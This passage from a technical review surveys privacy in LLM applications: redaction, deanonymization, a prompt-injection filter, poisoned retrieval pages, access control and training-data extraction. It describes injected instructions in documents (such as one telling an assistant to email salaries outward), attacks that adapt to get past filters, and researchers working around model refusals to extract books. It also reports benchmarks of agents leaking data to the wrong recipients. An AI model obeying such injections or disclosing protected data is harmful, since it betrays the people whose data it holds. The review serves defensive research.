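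They also reported no false-positive rate. *RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) comes closest, by measuring how many harmless facts a redactor destroys. Jeon, Kim and Shin listed 8,053 facts that a reader could infer from 514 student essays, Enron emails and US government emails. Each redactor received a written policy, such as one protecting the terms of a negotiation, and had to remove only the facts the policy covered. Another model then checked which facts a reader could still infer. Averaged over the 11 models tested, the results were as follows.

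| Method | Sensitive facts removed | Harmless facts lost |
|---|---|---|
| Masking words and phrases | 41% | 21% |
| Rewriting the text once | 59% | 37% |
| Rewriting it twice | 67% | 46% |

GPT-5 mini removed the most sensitive facts, 81% after two rewrites, but it also removed 62% of the harmless ones. Masking did about equally badly with almost every model, probably because a business plan is spread across a whole email, so deleting a single phrase doesn't remove it.

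Tools can score far better on their own test sets. Jathanna reports an F1 score of 98.87% on 1,124 queries, but chose the detection thresholds using those same queries. *RedactionBench* is a tougher test, with 200 documents, most of them based on real ones. Its score rises when a tool covers details that are sensitive in any setting and falls when it covers harmless text. The best large models averaged 0.71 out of 1, while OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a small model that can run on a user's device, scored 0.58. This gap is a problem for prompt redaction because sending a prompt to a large cloud model for cleaning would expose the details the user wants to hide.

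### What masking does to the answer

Agyemang and colleagues had a small model answer 50 prompts containing personal details, each in original and redacted form, and then judge which of the two answers was better. It chose the answer to the original prompt 78% of the time. They call this loss of quality modest, but the figure would have been about 50% if redaction had made no difference. A judge from a different model family gave a similar result on 20 prompts.

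Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*. They used 315 real chatbot messages, each with at least three personal details. Their software could mask each detail, generalise it (turning "New York" into "a city in the U.S.") or keep it. It started with everything masked as far as possible and revealed a little more at each step, until a judge model rated the answer as good as the one to the original message. With GPT-5, the software could mask 85.7% of the details and generalise another 8.6%, leaving only 5.7% unchanged. With Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, it had to leave 69.7% of the details unchanged.

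These two results are compatible. Agyemang and colleagues masked everything the detector found and used a small model, while Zhou and colleagues kept the details the answer needed and got their best result from a much stronger model. They also put the real details back before judging the answers. This suggests that most personal details in a prompt are probably unnecessary, but a few, such as Halina's medication, matter a great deal.

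The search can't protect anyone, because it compares each answer with the answer to the unmasked message, so the model must already have received that message. A practical tool would have to predict which details are needed. Zhou and colleagues tested whether models could make this prediction without the search. The models did poorly, often generalising a detail that they could have masked.

Substitutes probably harm answers less than placeholders do. On BERTScore, an automatic measure of how close two texts are in meaning, Jathanna's substitutes scored 94.85% and placeholders 81.59%. But a text can score high and still contain a factual error, such as the wrong month.

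### Tools that help people redact their own messages

Software can't reliably tell which details matter, so some tools leave the decision to the user. *Rescriber* (2024) is a browser extension that highlights sensitive details in a ChatGPT message before the user sends it and offers to replace them. A user could accept the suggestion for a phone number and reject one for a medication.

People are fairly good at spotting obvious identifiers. In *RedactionBench*, 85 people redacted excerpts from documents. They covered 89.4% of the details that the benchmark's creators considered sensitive in any setting, and only about 6% of the harmless passages. They disagreed much more about details whose sensitivity depends on context. They covered 47.7% of these on average, but some people redacted nearly all of them and others almost none, so one default setting would not suit everyone. On the study's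 48 documents, the pooled human choices scored 0.77 and the best large models scored 0.81.

Letting people edit their answers freely can lead them to reveal more. In *Disclose with Care* (2026), 188 people answered a chatbot's questions about using AI in job interviews. One group could then edit their answers freely, another received suggestions from an AI, and a third could not edit. Some people who edited freely added explanations and revealed more than before. Those who received AI suggestions made small, focused edits that kept the substance of their answers.

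People are worse at hiding what a reader could infer. In *Beyond PII* (2025), participants guessed what a model could infer about a text's author, then tried to rewrite the text to prevent it. According to Zhou and colleagues' summary of research on this question, people underestimate what models can infer and often choose methods that don't work, such as paraphrasing. Halina might delete her name and rephrase the line about the bakery, but that line would still identify her.

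In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), students who tried a redaction tool built into a chatbot mostly liked the idea. One said it would have to work with every chatbot, or with one they already used. None of these studies followed people for months of ordinary work, when they might start dismissing the suggestions.

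### What cleaned text still reveals

*A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) tests whether someone who knows a little about a person could find that person's record in a cleaned dataset and learn the rest. The records are patient descriptions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions. The attacker knows three facts about a patient, worded differently from the record. Software searches the cleaned dataset for the record that best matches them, and a model then compares that record with the original, fact by fact.

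After cleaning with Microsoft's commercial Azure tool, the attacker could still obtain 74% of the original information, compared with 85% from the uncleaned dataset. The tool therefore removed about an eighth of what the attacker could otherwise have learned. The search found the right patient 79% of the time after cleaning, down from 92% before.

A more aggressive method protected privacy better. In three rounds, GPT-4o guessed attributes such as the patient's age and occupation, then rewrote the text to prevent those guesses. This cut the available information to 47% and correct matches to 54%. It also lowered accuracy on the exam questions from 69% to 62%, while Azure's tool had lowered it by only two points. Synthetic records from a model trained with differential privacy revealed far less information, about 10%, but were useless for the exam. Even at a very weak privacy setting, accuracy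 was 42%, compared with 44% for a model that saw no patient description.

Much of the surviving 74% was medical history and test results, which Azure's tool isn't designed to remove and which a researcher would want to keep. The result is a fair criticism of calling such a dataset anonymous, but it doesn't show that the tool failed to work as designed. The attack assumes that the attacker knows three facts from the record and that the patient is in the dataset. The patients were fictional, and real hospital notes could be easier or harder to tell apart.

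Agyemang and colleagues found the same weakness in prompts. They wrote descriptions such as a chief financial officer whose wife works at a competitor, redacted them, and used a small model to judge whether the text still identified the same person or organisation. The result was yes for 19 of 20 prompts, the same number as before redaction, and for all 20 after another model had rephrased them. The model had been given the right answer, which makes this an easy test for an attacker to pass.

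### Finding one person among thousands

A harder test is to search for the author of cleaned text. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers summarised each user's posts, removed names, links and usernames, and gave the summary to an AI agent with web search. The agent correctly named 226 users (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

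The agent could search the whole web, so Lermen and colleagues also ran a test with a known number of candidates. They took 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each owner's account among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. One model summarised every account, and the software shortlisted the 100 summaries closest to each profile. A second model picked the best match, and a third rated its confidence in that match so that the attacker could act only on confident ones. Precision is again the share of guesses that are right.

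At 99% precision, the attack found 45.1% of the people, compared with 0.1% for an older method that matched lists of attributes such as cities and programming languages. At 90% precision, the share found fell slowly as the number of candidates grew, from 68% among 1,000 candidates to 55% among 89,000.

How much a person has written matters more. In another experiment, the attack tried to match Reddit users across film forums, among 9,781 candidates, using only their opinions of films. It matched 2.8% of users at 99% precision. At 90% precision, it matched 3.1% of those who had discussed one film in both places, but 48.1% of those who had discussed ten or more. A year of masked prompts under the same account could therefore reveal a lot, even if a single one reveals little.

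In these tests, every person had a matching account somewhere among the candidates. A real attacker often won't know that. If π is the share of people who do have a match, then

precision = π × R / (π × R + π × W + (1 − π) × F)

where R is the share of matchable people whom the attacker identifies correctly, W is the share matched to the wrong account, and F is the share of people without a match for whom the attacker names someone anyway. Suppose R is 45%, W is 0.5% and F is 1%. If everyone has a match, precision is about 99%. If only one person in a hundred does, it falls to about 31%, and most of the people the attacker accuses are innocent. An attacker can respond by acting only on the most confident matches. In a test with 10,000 candidates, Lermen and colleagues estimated that their attack could still find about 9% of matchable people at 90% precision, even if only one person in 10,000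 had a match.

These rates are probably too high for well-redacted text. People who link their accounts publicly may be less careful than those who want to stay anonymous, and the cleaning was light. It left in institutions, demographic details and the names of people the user knew, many of which a good redaction tool would mask. Lermen and colleagues also cite earlier work in which even the best models struggled to identify people in anonymised court decisions.

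One of their tests used 125 interviews with scientists about their use of AI, which Anthropic had redacted before publishing. The agent tried to identify the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research. It correctly identified nine and got two wrong, as far as the researchers could judge by hand. The scientists' descriptions of their projects probably revealed who they were, but without those descriptions the interviews would have been of little use.

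### Removing hidden instructions from documents

A filter that protects a model from its input can leave names and phone numbers in a CV, but it must remove a sentence telling the model to recommend the candidate. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, built a filter that reads each outside document before the main model does and passes on a cleaned copy.

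The researchers made the filter by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's open model, on about 19,000 examples from a public dataset. Each example had a task and some text to work on. The researchers inserted the instruction from one example into the text of another, at the start, the end or a random point in between, and trained the filter to output the text without the inserted instruction. They also included untouched examples so the filter would learn to copy harmless text unchanged. Early versions tended to invent an ending when a document stopped abruptly, so the researchers added examples that broke off partway through.

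The filter also receives the user's request. In an early experiment without the request, the filter blocked every attack in one benchmark, but only by deleting every sentence that looked like an instruction. If a user asked for a summary of an email about the week's chores, that filter would delete the list of chores because it consists of instructions.

Wang and colleagues tested the finished filter on attacks hidden in ordinary text and in the output of an AI agent's tools. It had the following effects on GPT-4o and on an unfiltered copy of Llama 3.1 8B.

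| Test | Without DataFilter | With DataFilter |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, GPT-4o agent, strongest standard attack (AgentDojo) | 42.5% | 0.0% |
| Attack success, GPT-4o, plain instructions in tool output (InjecAgent) | 34.4% | 2.0% |
| Attack success, Llama 3.1 8B, fake completed answer followed by an instruction (SEP) | 95.0% | 4.6% |
| Tasks completed, GPT-4o agent, no attack (AgentDojo) | 81.4% | 79.4% |
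| Tasks completed, GPT-4o agent, under the strongest standard attack (AgentDojo) | 45.8% | 72.4% |

DataFilter's main advantage over its rivals is the small loss in the fourth row. DataSentinel, a detector that rejects suspicious documents, raised so many false alarms that the agent completed only 36.6% of its tasks when nobody was attacking it. PromptArmor, which asks GPT-4.1 to find the hidden instruction and then deletes it, blocked attacks on the agent almost as well as DataFilter but reduced completed tasks to 72.2%. DataFilter added less than a tenth of a cent and about half a second to each task. It works poorly when the user's request is very long, so a developer may have to extract a short version.

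Filters like DataFilter do badly against determined attackers who adapt. Simple hand-written attempts to fool DataFilter failed, but 83% of attacks succeeded when a strong model searched for wording the filter would miss.

### False documents and saved notes

A document can mislead a model without containing any instruction. Suppose a travel company's assistant answers questions from an internal wiki, and someone changes the refund period on one page from 14 days to 90. The assistant would tell customers they have 90 days. DataFilter would pass the page unchanged, because it was trained to copy relevant statements and delete only instructions. The attacks in all three of its security benchmarks were also instructions, so the low success rates in the table don't apply to false facts.

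False documents pose a threat in retrieval out of proportion to their number, because the assistant reads only the few pages that best match the question. If one page in a store of a million is false and the assistant fetches it along with four others, it makes up a fifth of the pages the model reads. Even a filter with high recall across the whole store gives little protection to users asking about refunds if it misses a false page on that subject.

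A developer could have the model answer from each of the five pages separately and take the most common answer, similar to the voting models described in the theory section. Four true pages would then outvote one false page. This doesn't help if only one page gives the refund period, which is how most companies would want to organise a wiki. Restricting who can edit that page and keeping a record of changes protects such facts better. A false page is also easier to fix than poisoned training data, because deleting it ends the problem without retraining, unless the assistant has already saved the false fact elsewhere.

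An assistant that keeps notes between sessions may copy false information into them. If it copies a false refund period from a wiki, the note stays wrong after the wiki is corrected. Hidden instructions can also get into the notes, because the filter has many chances to miss one. If it misses 2% of injections and the assistant has read 50 documents that each contain one, the chance that at least one gets through is about 64%, assuming the misses are independent. If the application treats its saved notes as trustworthy, it won't filter an injection again once it is in a note. Filtering notes each time the model rereads them would take little compute, but a filter that missed an injection the first time may well miss it again.

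Developers can also redact a store's contents to protect the people described in it. *SD-RAG* (2026) describes a system that removes sensitive details from retrieved text before it reaches the model. A hostile user who tricks the model can then extract less, because those details aren't in the input. The design assumes the documents are harmless, so it protects against hostile questions but not malicious documents planted in the store.

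Redacting at that stage still leaves the details in the store's search index. Retrieval systems usually represent each text as an embedding, the same kind of list of numbers that the anomaly detectors used to look for poison. In their web security survey *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) describe how someone who intercepts the embeddings of search queries can reconstruct personal data from them. If Halina's clinic ran an assistant over its patient notes, it would therefore have to mask her name in both the notes and the staff's questions before computing embeddings. This would make it harder for her doctor to find her file.

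## Experiments on telling a model what to withhold and on limiting what it can read

Masking a detail hides it from everyone, including people who are entitled to see it. A company's HR chatbot, for example, should be able to tell a manager what someone on her team earns, but should not tell that person's colleagues. The developer can write this rule into the system prompt and rely on the model to follow it, or have software check the user's access rights before any document reaches the model.

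### One salary question, two designs

Suppose Tomas, an engineer, asks the assistant what his colleague Priya earns. Later Ruth, who manages Priya, asks the same thing.

In the first design, the application fetches the records that best match the question, so Priya's pay record goes into the model's input whether Tomas or Ruth asks. The input also contains the user's name and job, and an instruction to reveal a salary only to that employee's manager. The model should refuse Tomas and answer Ruth. But Tomas might write that he is standing in for Ruth this week, and whether he gets the salary then depends on how the model handles that claim.

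Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Conductor*, describe a version of the second design, built for a clinic. Each document has a label that states how sensitive it is and which roles may read it. A separate table records which people each user is responsible for. Applied to the salary question, it works like this:

1. The search produces a list of matching documents, without their text.
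2. The software looks up Tomas's role. The label on Priya's pay record doesn't list engineers, so the software refuses.
3. The model receives only the documents that passed, and tells Tomas it has no information about Priya's pay.

Ruth passes because the label lists managers and the table links her to Priya. Another team's manager would fail the second check. The decision doesn't depend on how the question is worded, so claiming to stand in for Ruth doesn't help Tomas.

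### How often models tell the wrong person

Researchers have mostly tested the two designs separately. Tests of telling a model what to withhold usually start from contextual integrity, the context-based theory of privacy described earlier. On ConfAIde, an early benchmark, GPT-4 revealed private information in inappropriate contexts 39% of the time, according to *Loyal Agents* (2026). PrivacyLens (2024) extended the test to what agents do with their tools, and found substantial leakage even when the prompt included privacy instructions.

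Newer benchmarks use longer tasks. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tests agents that operate websites, and *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tests assistants that remember facts from earlier chats. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) and *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) test office assistants. All four measure leaks in ordinary use, with no attacker, and use another model to judge what leaked.

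| Study | Task | What counts as a violation | Lowest and highest rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zharmagambetov and colleagues | 246 jobs on copies of a shop, a forum and a coding site, using chats or emails that also contain irrelevant private details | An irrelevant private detail appears in something the agent types | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 10%, GPT-4o mini 46% |
| Mireshghallah and colleagues | Messages to landlords, doctors, banks and others, written with about 147 remembered facts about the user | Share of facts the model ever gives to a wrong recipient, over five attempts at each message | GPT-4o 15%, Qwen-3 32B 69% |
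| Fu and colleagues | 125 workplace messages, each with four facts to include and four to withhold | At least one of the four withheld facts gets out | DeepSeek-R1 16%, Grok-3 51% |
| Guo and colleagues | 936 office tasks across 11 applications | At least one protected detail reaches someone who should not have it | Claude Opus 5 32.5%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 94.4% |

The last row has the newest models and the highest rates, but it doesn't show that models are getting worse, because Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol had already leaked. They also worded the tasks to encourage oversharing, for example by asking for a self-contained briefing. Their rates are useful for comparing agents, not for estimating how often an office assistant leaks. *Capable but Careless* (2026) gives the same warning about its own stress test, in which agents that were about equally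 good at their tasks differed by more than 80 percentage points in leakage.

Leak rates also varied with the software around the model. GPT-6 Astra leaked in 36.9% of Guo and colleagues' tasks with one agent framework and in 45.0% with another. Over five runs of each task, the share of tasks with at least one leak rose from 32.5% to 46.0% for Claude Opus 5. On average, the agents leaked 84.7% of personal preferences and 76.5% of booking details, but only 17.1% of credit card details. They were much better at withholding details that look sensitive in any context than details that are sensitive only for a certain reader. Guo and colleagues didn't give the agents the privacy rules, so an agent explicitly told not to reveal salaries might do better.

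A model can also have a low violation rate because it leaves out information it should include. In Fu and colleagues' test, DeepSeek-R1 had the fewest violations but included only 53% of the facts its messages needed. GPT-5 included 93% of the needed facts but had violations in 27.8% of cases.

### Assistants with memory

Mireshghallah and colleagues put every remembered fact into the model's input with each request, as some commercial assistants do. Some of the resulting messages were absurd. One message to emergency room staff mentioned a withheld $3,500 bonus, and another to a landlord disclosed that the user's nursing licence had been suspended.

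Such slips add up over many tasks. GPT-5 had revealed 0.1% of a user's facts to someone who shouldn't have them after one task, and 9.6% after 40 tasks. With five attempts at each of the 40 tasks, it revealed 25.1%. The model leaked different facts when given the same request again, so a developer who tests each request only once will miss many of the leaks.

GPT-5 had also decided which facts belonged in which message, so the test may have favoured it. Mireshghallah and colleagues kept only the clearest cases, where GPT-5 gave the same answer while playing people with three different attitudes to privacy. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) adds that many of the memories make sense only when read with others, and that a large part of the published labels is missing, which makes the results hard to reproduce.

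*MemArena* (2026) tested whether assistants with memory systems withhold a person's protected facts from people who shouldn't have them. When the assistants withheld a fact, it was because they didn't have it, not because they applied a permission. With one common search method, the conversation containing the secret was missing from the top ten results for 76.7% of the forbidden questions. Improving the search could therefore make such an assistant leak more.

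### What a privacy instruction changes

Instructions reduce leaks, though by very different amounts. Zharmagambetov and colleagues told agents that the data might include details they shouldn't use, listed the sensitive categories and added worked examples. GPT-4o's leak rate fell from 36% to 8.5%, while the share of tasks it completed fell from 45.5% to 41.5%. All six models still leaked data in between 6% and 18% of tasks.

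In experiments by Fu and colleagues, a general instruction to withhold sensitive information helped much less. It lowered GPT-5's violation rate from 27.8% to 21.3%, but also lowered the share of needed facts the model included from 93% to 81%. Asking the model to think first about the sender's and recipient's roles gave a similar violation rate and kept 85% of the needed facts. Mireshghallah and colleagues found the same trade-off when stricter prompts mostly made GPT-5 share less of everything.

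Users can undo the benefit without meaning to. When Fu and colleagues had the user list the sources the agent should use, GPT-5's violation rate nearly doubled and it included fewer of the needed facts. If Ruth asks the assistant for a reference for Priya and tells it to use Priya's personnel file, she makes a leak more likely.

Zharmagambetov and colleagues asked five models whether they would share a given detail, and concluded that the answers make models look more careful than they are. However, the figures they give there for actual behaviour match the task-completion rates in their main results, not the privacy scores. With the privacy scores, the conclusion still holds for GPT-4o, which scored 91.5% when asked and 63.8% in action, and for GPT-4o mini, but the two Llama models did better in action than when asked.

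Even an instruction that works nearly every time may not protect salary data well enough. If a model breaks the rule in 1% of cases and employees ask 200 forbidden questions, the chance of at least one leak is about 87%, assuming the failures are independent. The failure rate can also change after testing. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that fine-tuning for a harmless purpose, such as making a model more helpful, can cause it to bring up private information from its memory where it is irrelevant. In *Got a Secret?* (2026), agents became more likely to disclose sensitive details after seeing other agents do so.

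### Instructions and output filters under attack

Instructions are even less reliable under attack. *GapLeak* (2026) reports that telling web agents to use as little data as possible only partly reduced leaks when manipulated websites steered the agents. The instruction also lowered the share of tasks they completed.

A developer can add an output filter, which checks the answer before the user sees it. The filter that Zharmagambetov and colleagues tried, a model that reviewed the agent's final output, did poorly even without an attacker. In *Protection Is Not One Event*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a stricter filter under attack, which deleted any passage that matched eight consecutive words of a protected document. Models copied long passages from protected documents in 64% to 89% of cases without the filter and in none with it. But an attacker who could ask three questions,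 adapting each to the previous reply, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from Qwen3-8B, because the model could state them in other words.

That filter would suit a publisher worried about copied chapters better than an HR department. A salary filter could look for sums of money, but it would miss a description such as "just under twice what a new starter gets". It would also have to let Priya's salary through when Ruth asks, so it would need to check Ruth's access rights. Software that can check access rights could do so earlier and keep Priya's record from the model when Tomas asks.

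Filters can also miss leaks in languages other than English and in a model's reasoning. Liu and colleagues cite a filter that blocked English-language attempts to extract data but still leaked in 7.5% of Arabic queries and 17.5% of Swahili ones. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Personalized Privacy Control in LLMs via Attention Head Intervention* (2026) cites work in which that reasoning leaked sensitive information although the final answer looked acceptable. A filter that checks only the answer won't stop such leaks if users can read the reasoning.

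### Models trained to respect roles

Another option is to train a model on examples of who may know what. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) compares small classifiers that only grant or deny a request with models that also write the answer. On one dataset, a classifier based on ModernBERT wrongly granted 18.3% of the forbidden requests and wrongly denied 5.5% of the permitted ones. Llama 3.1 8B, which wrote the answers itself, wrongly granted 25.8% and wrongly denied 19.5%, error rates too high for an HR department to keep using it.

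*Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) tested models that turn questions into database queries under explicit rules for each role. A separate verification step made refusals more precise, and fine-tuning helped models apply permissions without that step. With both methods, models that leaked less tended to refuse too much. *ARBITER* (2025) put AI-driven filters around a retrieval system and reached 85% accuracy, which the paper describes as too low for deployment. Liu and colleagues point out that a simple fixed filter scored higher in the same test.

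Training looks more promising for judgements about context. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to withhold details according to the situation. On the CIMemories test, the model revealed under 5% of facts to a wrong recipient over 48 tasks, compared with about 26% before training. That rate would be tolerable for trivial personal details but too high for payroll data.

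### Checking rights before the model reads

Thornton and colleagues tested their software on 24 invented users and 105 documents, which gives 2,520 user-document pairs. The written policy permitted 259 of these pairs and forbade the other 2,261, and the software followed it every time. The test did not assess whether the policy was any good, and it assumed that all users acted in good faith.

The place where the check happens matters. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares three arrangements:

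- The store keeps access rights with each piece of text and filters during the search. This works if the rights are accurate, but a change of policy means updating every affected piece.
- The most sensitive material goes into a separate store. This gives strong protection but duplicates documents that several groups need.
- The search returns everything and the application then drops what the user may not see. This is the easiest to build, but the store has already handed over the forbidden text, and one bug in the filter lets it reach the model.

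Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Namboothiri in which the third arrangement exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of queries. *Securing the Agent* (2026) reports that searches without any permission check returned other customers' data in 98% to 100% of probes.

In *Beyond Similarity Search*, Budigi and Sirigiri (2026) instead had the database enforce the rules, in a test with 50,000 documents. According to Liu and colleagues, leaks between customers fell from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries, a difference of about two queries, which is too few to prove much. A better argument for this design is that the database applies the rule to every query, so it doesn't depend on each programmer remembering it. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) makes this point about agents. If an agent has 10 tools that read 20 protected tables, there are up to 200 places where a programmer can forget the filter, and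 none of those mistakes produces an error message.

A payroll database needs finer checks than a folder of documents. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) recommends separate checks on the person the question is about, the business area and the individual field. A team leader might then see an employee's job title and start date, while the software masks the employee's salary.

Studies of access control report encouraging results, but their tests were not very demanding. In Liu and colleagues' survey, 96% of the 26 studies that mainly measured access control reported an improvement. Only 11 of the survey's 118 studies let the attacker make several queries and adapt, and nearly all the researchers tested defences they had built themselves.

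### What access control cannot fix

The software enforces whatever permissions are already set. If someone in finance once shared a payroll spreadsheet with the whole company, Tomas has permission to open it. He might never have come across it while browsing folders, but the assistant will find it when he asks about Priya.

Having a model write the permissions doesn't solve this. Thornton and colleagues had six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, one of them in two configurations, label their documents. The resulting labels let through between 9 and 64 of the forbidden combinations and blocked between 26 and 100 of the permitted ones. Labelling the same documents five times changed between 13 and 124 decisions, depending on the model. The models were fairly good at judging how sensitive a document was but much less reliable on who should read it, which often can't be determined from the text.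 Priya's payslip, for example, doesn't show who manages her. One person wrote the reference labels, so some of the apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements, but that doesn't explain why the same model's labels changed between runs.

Access control also can't protect Priya's salary if the company fine-tuned the assistant on payroll data, because file permissions don't apply to the model's weights.

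The hardest case is when someone else manipulates a permitted user's session. Suppose Ruth asks an assistant for a summary of feedback from her team, and one comment contains hidden instructions to email everyone's salary to an outside address. Ruth is allowed to read both the comment and the salaries, so every check passes. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes how an attacker with few privileges can exploit this weakness by planting instructions in a document that anyone can read. Filters that remove such instructions help, but some attacks get past them.

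One remedy is to limit the assistant to the data a task needs, even when the user is entitled to more. For example, an assistant summarizing feedback doesn't need the payroll. AirGapAgent (2024) works this way, according to *Loyal Agents*. However, deciding what a task needs requires judgement, and when Zharmagambetov and colleagues had GPT-4o remove irrelevant data before each task, the results were unsatisfactory. Fixed limits for each type of task would be cruder but more predictable. The software can also check where data is going. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) distinguishes permission to read data from permission to pass it to a third party, and checking for the second permission would stop the email.

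### What instructions can do that permissions cannot

The same distinction explains why instructions are still worth writing. Ruth is allowed to read Priya's salary, but if she asks for a note to her whole team about next year's budget, the salary shouldn't be in it. A permission on the pay record can't express that rule, because Ruth is allowed to open the record. The rule can instead go in the system prompt, as an instruction never to mention an individual's pay in a message to a group.

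Guo and colleagues recorded a failure of this kind. Someone in HR asked an agent running GPT-6 Astra to send a hiring manager an update on a candidate. The agent found a background check among the files and included details from it in the update. The HR user had permission to read the file, so checking the user's access rights would not have stopped the agent.

A developer can also add an instruction in a minute and change it the same day, without relabelling documents or altering a database. GPT-4o's leak rate fell from 36% to 8.5% with only a longer prompt. In Ruth's case, the harm from a failure depends on what the assistant is allowed to do next. If it only drafts the note, she can delete Priya's salary before sending it.

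## Measurements of deployed models and published training sets

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the training data and knew which secrets to look for. Outsiders who test a commercial chatbot usually don't know what text it was trained on or how the developer cleaned it. They can still measure what the finished product reveals with the developer's safeguards in place, and search published datasets for personal details that remain after cleaning.

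### Text recovered from commercial models

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr and colleagues collected terabytes of output from 17 open and partly open models and also tested ChatGPT. According to *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), which summarises the work, an attacker could extract gigabytes of training text from such models.

ChatGPT at first seemed to leak much less. The usual extraction test gives a model the start of a training document to continue, but a chatbot tends to reply to the text instead. Nasr and colleagues then found an attack that made ChatGPT output training text 150 times as often as in normal use. The longest passage was just over 4,000 characters long, and some of the recovered text contained personal data. OpenAI's safety training had made the memorized text harder to extract but had not removed it from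 the weights.

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could extract whole books from four newer commercial models. They gave each model the opening of a book, had it continue, and compared the output with the original. Their measure, near-verbatim recall, is the share of the book's words that the model reproduced in the right order, counting only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. The table shows the results for the first Harry Potter novel.

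| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The models' safeguards also differed. Gemini and Grok complied, but Claude and GPT-4.1 refused at first. The researchers needed 258 attempts to get past Claude's refusals and 5,179 to get past GPT-4.1's. GPT-4.1 then stopped at the end of the first chapter. The researchers recovered more text from it when they started afresh at each chapter and retried after refusals, so the 4.0% reflects both how often GPT-4.1 refused and how much it had memorized.

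Ahmed and colleagues warn against ranking the providers by these figures, because they tuned the settings separately for each model and mostly report a single run per book. They also picked books that another model, Llama 3.1 70B, was known to have memorized heavily, but most of their attempts on the 11 books still in copyright recovered 10% or less. Claude reproduced nearly all of four books, two of them in copyright, but none of the models could continue the romance novel *The Duchess War*. They tested the four models in August and September 2025, and newer models have since replaced them all.

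The percentages don't carry over to personal data, because a bestselling novel probably appears in the training data many times, in full copies and in quotations, while a private person's address may appear once. The finding that refusals and output filters didn't remove anything from the weights, and that a persistent user could get past them, is more general.

### Telling memorization from a lucky guess

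A model can match a short piece of its training text by chance, though it could not reproduce 6,658 words of a novel almost exactly that way. For example, it can complete "Yours" with "sincerely" without having memorized any particular letter. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should always run the same test on comparable text that the model cannot have trained on. If the model reproduces that text just as often, its success with the training text is not evidence of memorization.

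They turn this matched comparison into a statistical test:

1. Collect N control passages that resemble the training passages but date from after the model's training.
2. Score every passage by the probability that the model produces its exact ending when given its beginning.
3. Choose an acceptable false-positive rate α, and set the threshold at the control score whose rank from the top is α(N + 1), rounded down.
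4. Count a training passage as memorized only if its score is above the threshold.

With 4,999 controls and a false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold is the 50th-highest control score. A new passage from outside the training data would have at most a 1% chance of passing. This guarantee depends on how well the controls match the passage being tested. Cooper and colleagues point out that Arthur Conan Doyle can't write new Sherlock Holmes stories, so the best available controls for his stories are other mysteries. A passage that fails the test may still be memorized in a way the test didn't detect.

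The comparison was repeated on OLMo 2 32B, an open model whose training data is public, using 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 from after it as controls. The model produced the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.54% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the controls, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions could be guesses rather than memorized text. With 50 tokens, it succeeded on 0.74% of the training passages and one of the 5,000 controls, and that control contained text from the training data.

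Claims of extraction usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) criticises *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* for using a much lower minimum. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reports that fine-tuned commercial models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book, but it counts matches as short as five words. It also pools 100 outputs for each excerpt and prompts the model with detailed plot summaries that may give away some of the wording. Cooper accepts the paper's longest matches, which run to hundreds of consecutive words, as genuine. Cooper also worked on the two extraction studies described above, so the critique comes from within the field's dominant approach, but the lack of a control test in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* is a real gap.

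Personal details are nearly always shorter than 50 tokens, but their memorization can still be tested. A UK mobile number has nine digits after the initial 07, so a model that gives the right number for a named stranger on its first attempt is almost certainly not guessing. Email addresses are much easier to guess, so Furukawa and Oprea's attack on their model before fine-tuning effectively served as a matched comparison. A leak test that reports only how many email addresses were extracted, without such a baseline, will overstate memorization.

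Memorized text can also be practically impossible to extract. If a model produces a passage with probability p on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model outputs a passage with probability p on each attempt, a 95% chance of extracting it takes about 3/p attempts. Cooper and colleagues applied this calculation to Llama 3.1 70B and *The Da Vinci Code*, using a later book by the same author as the control. By their test, the model had memorized 68.5% of the novel, but only 12.3% of it would come out word for word within 100,000 attempts. Some memorized passages had probabilities near 10⁻²¹. At a thousand attempts per second, extracting one would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. The 12.3% therefore matters most for leakage, although prompting the model differently could raise it.

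### What comes out in ordinary use

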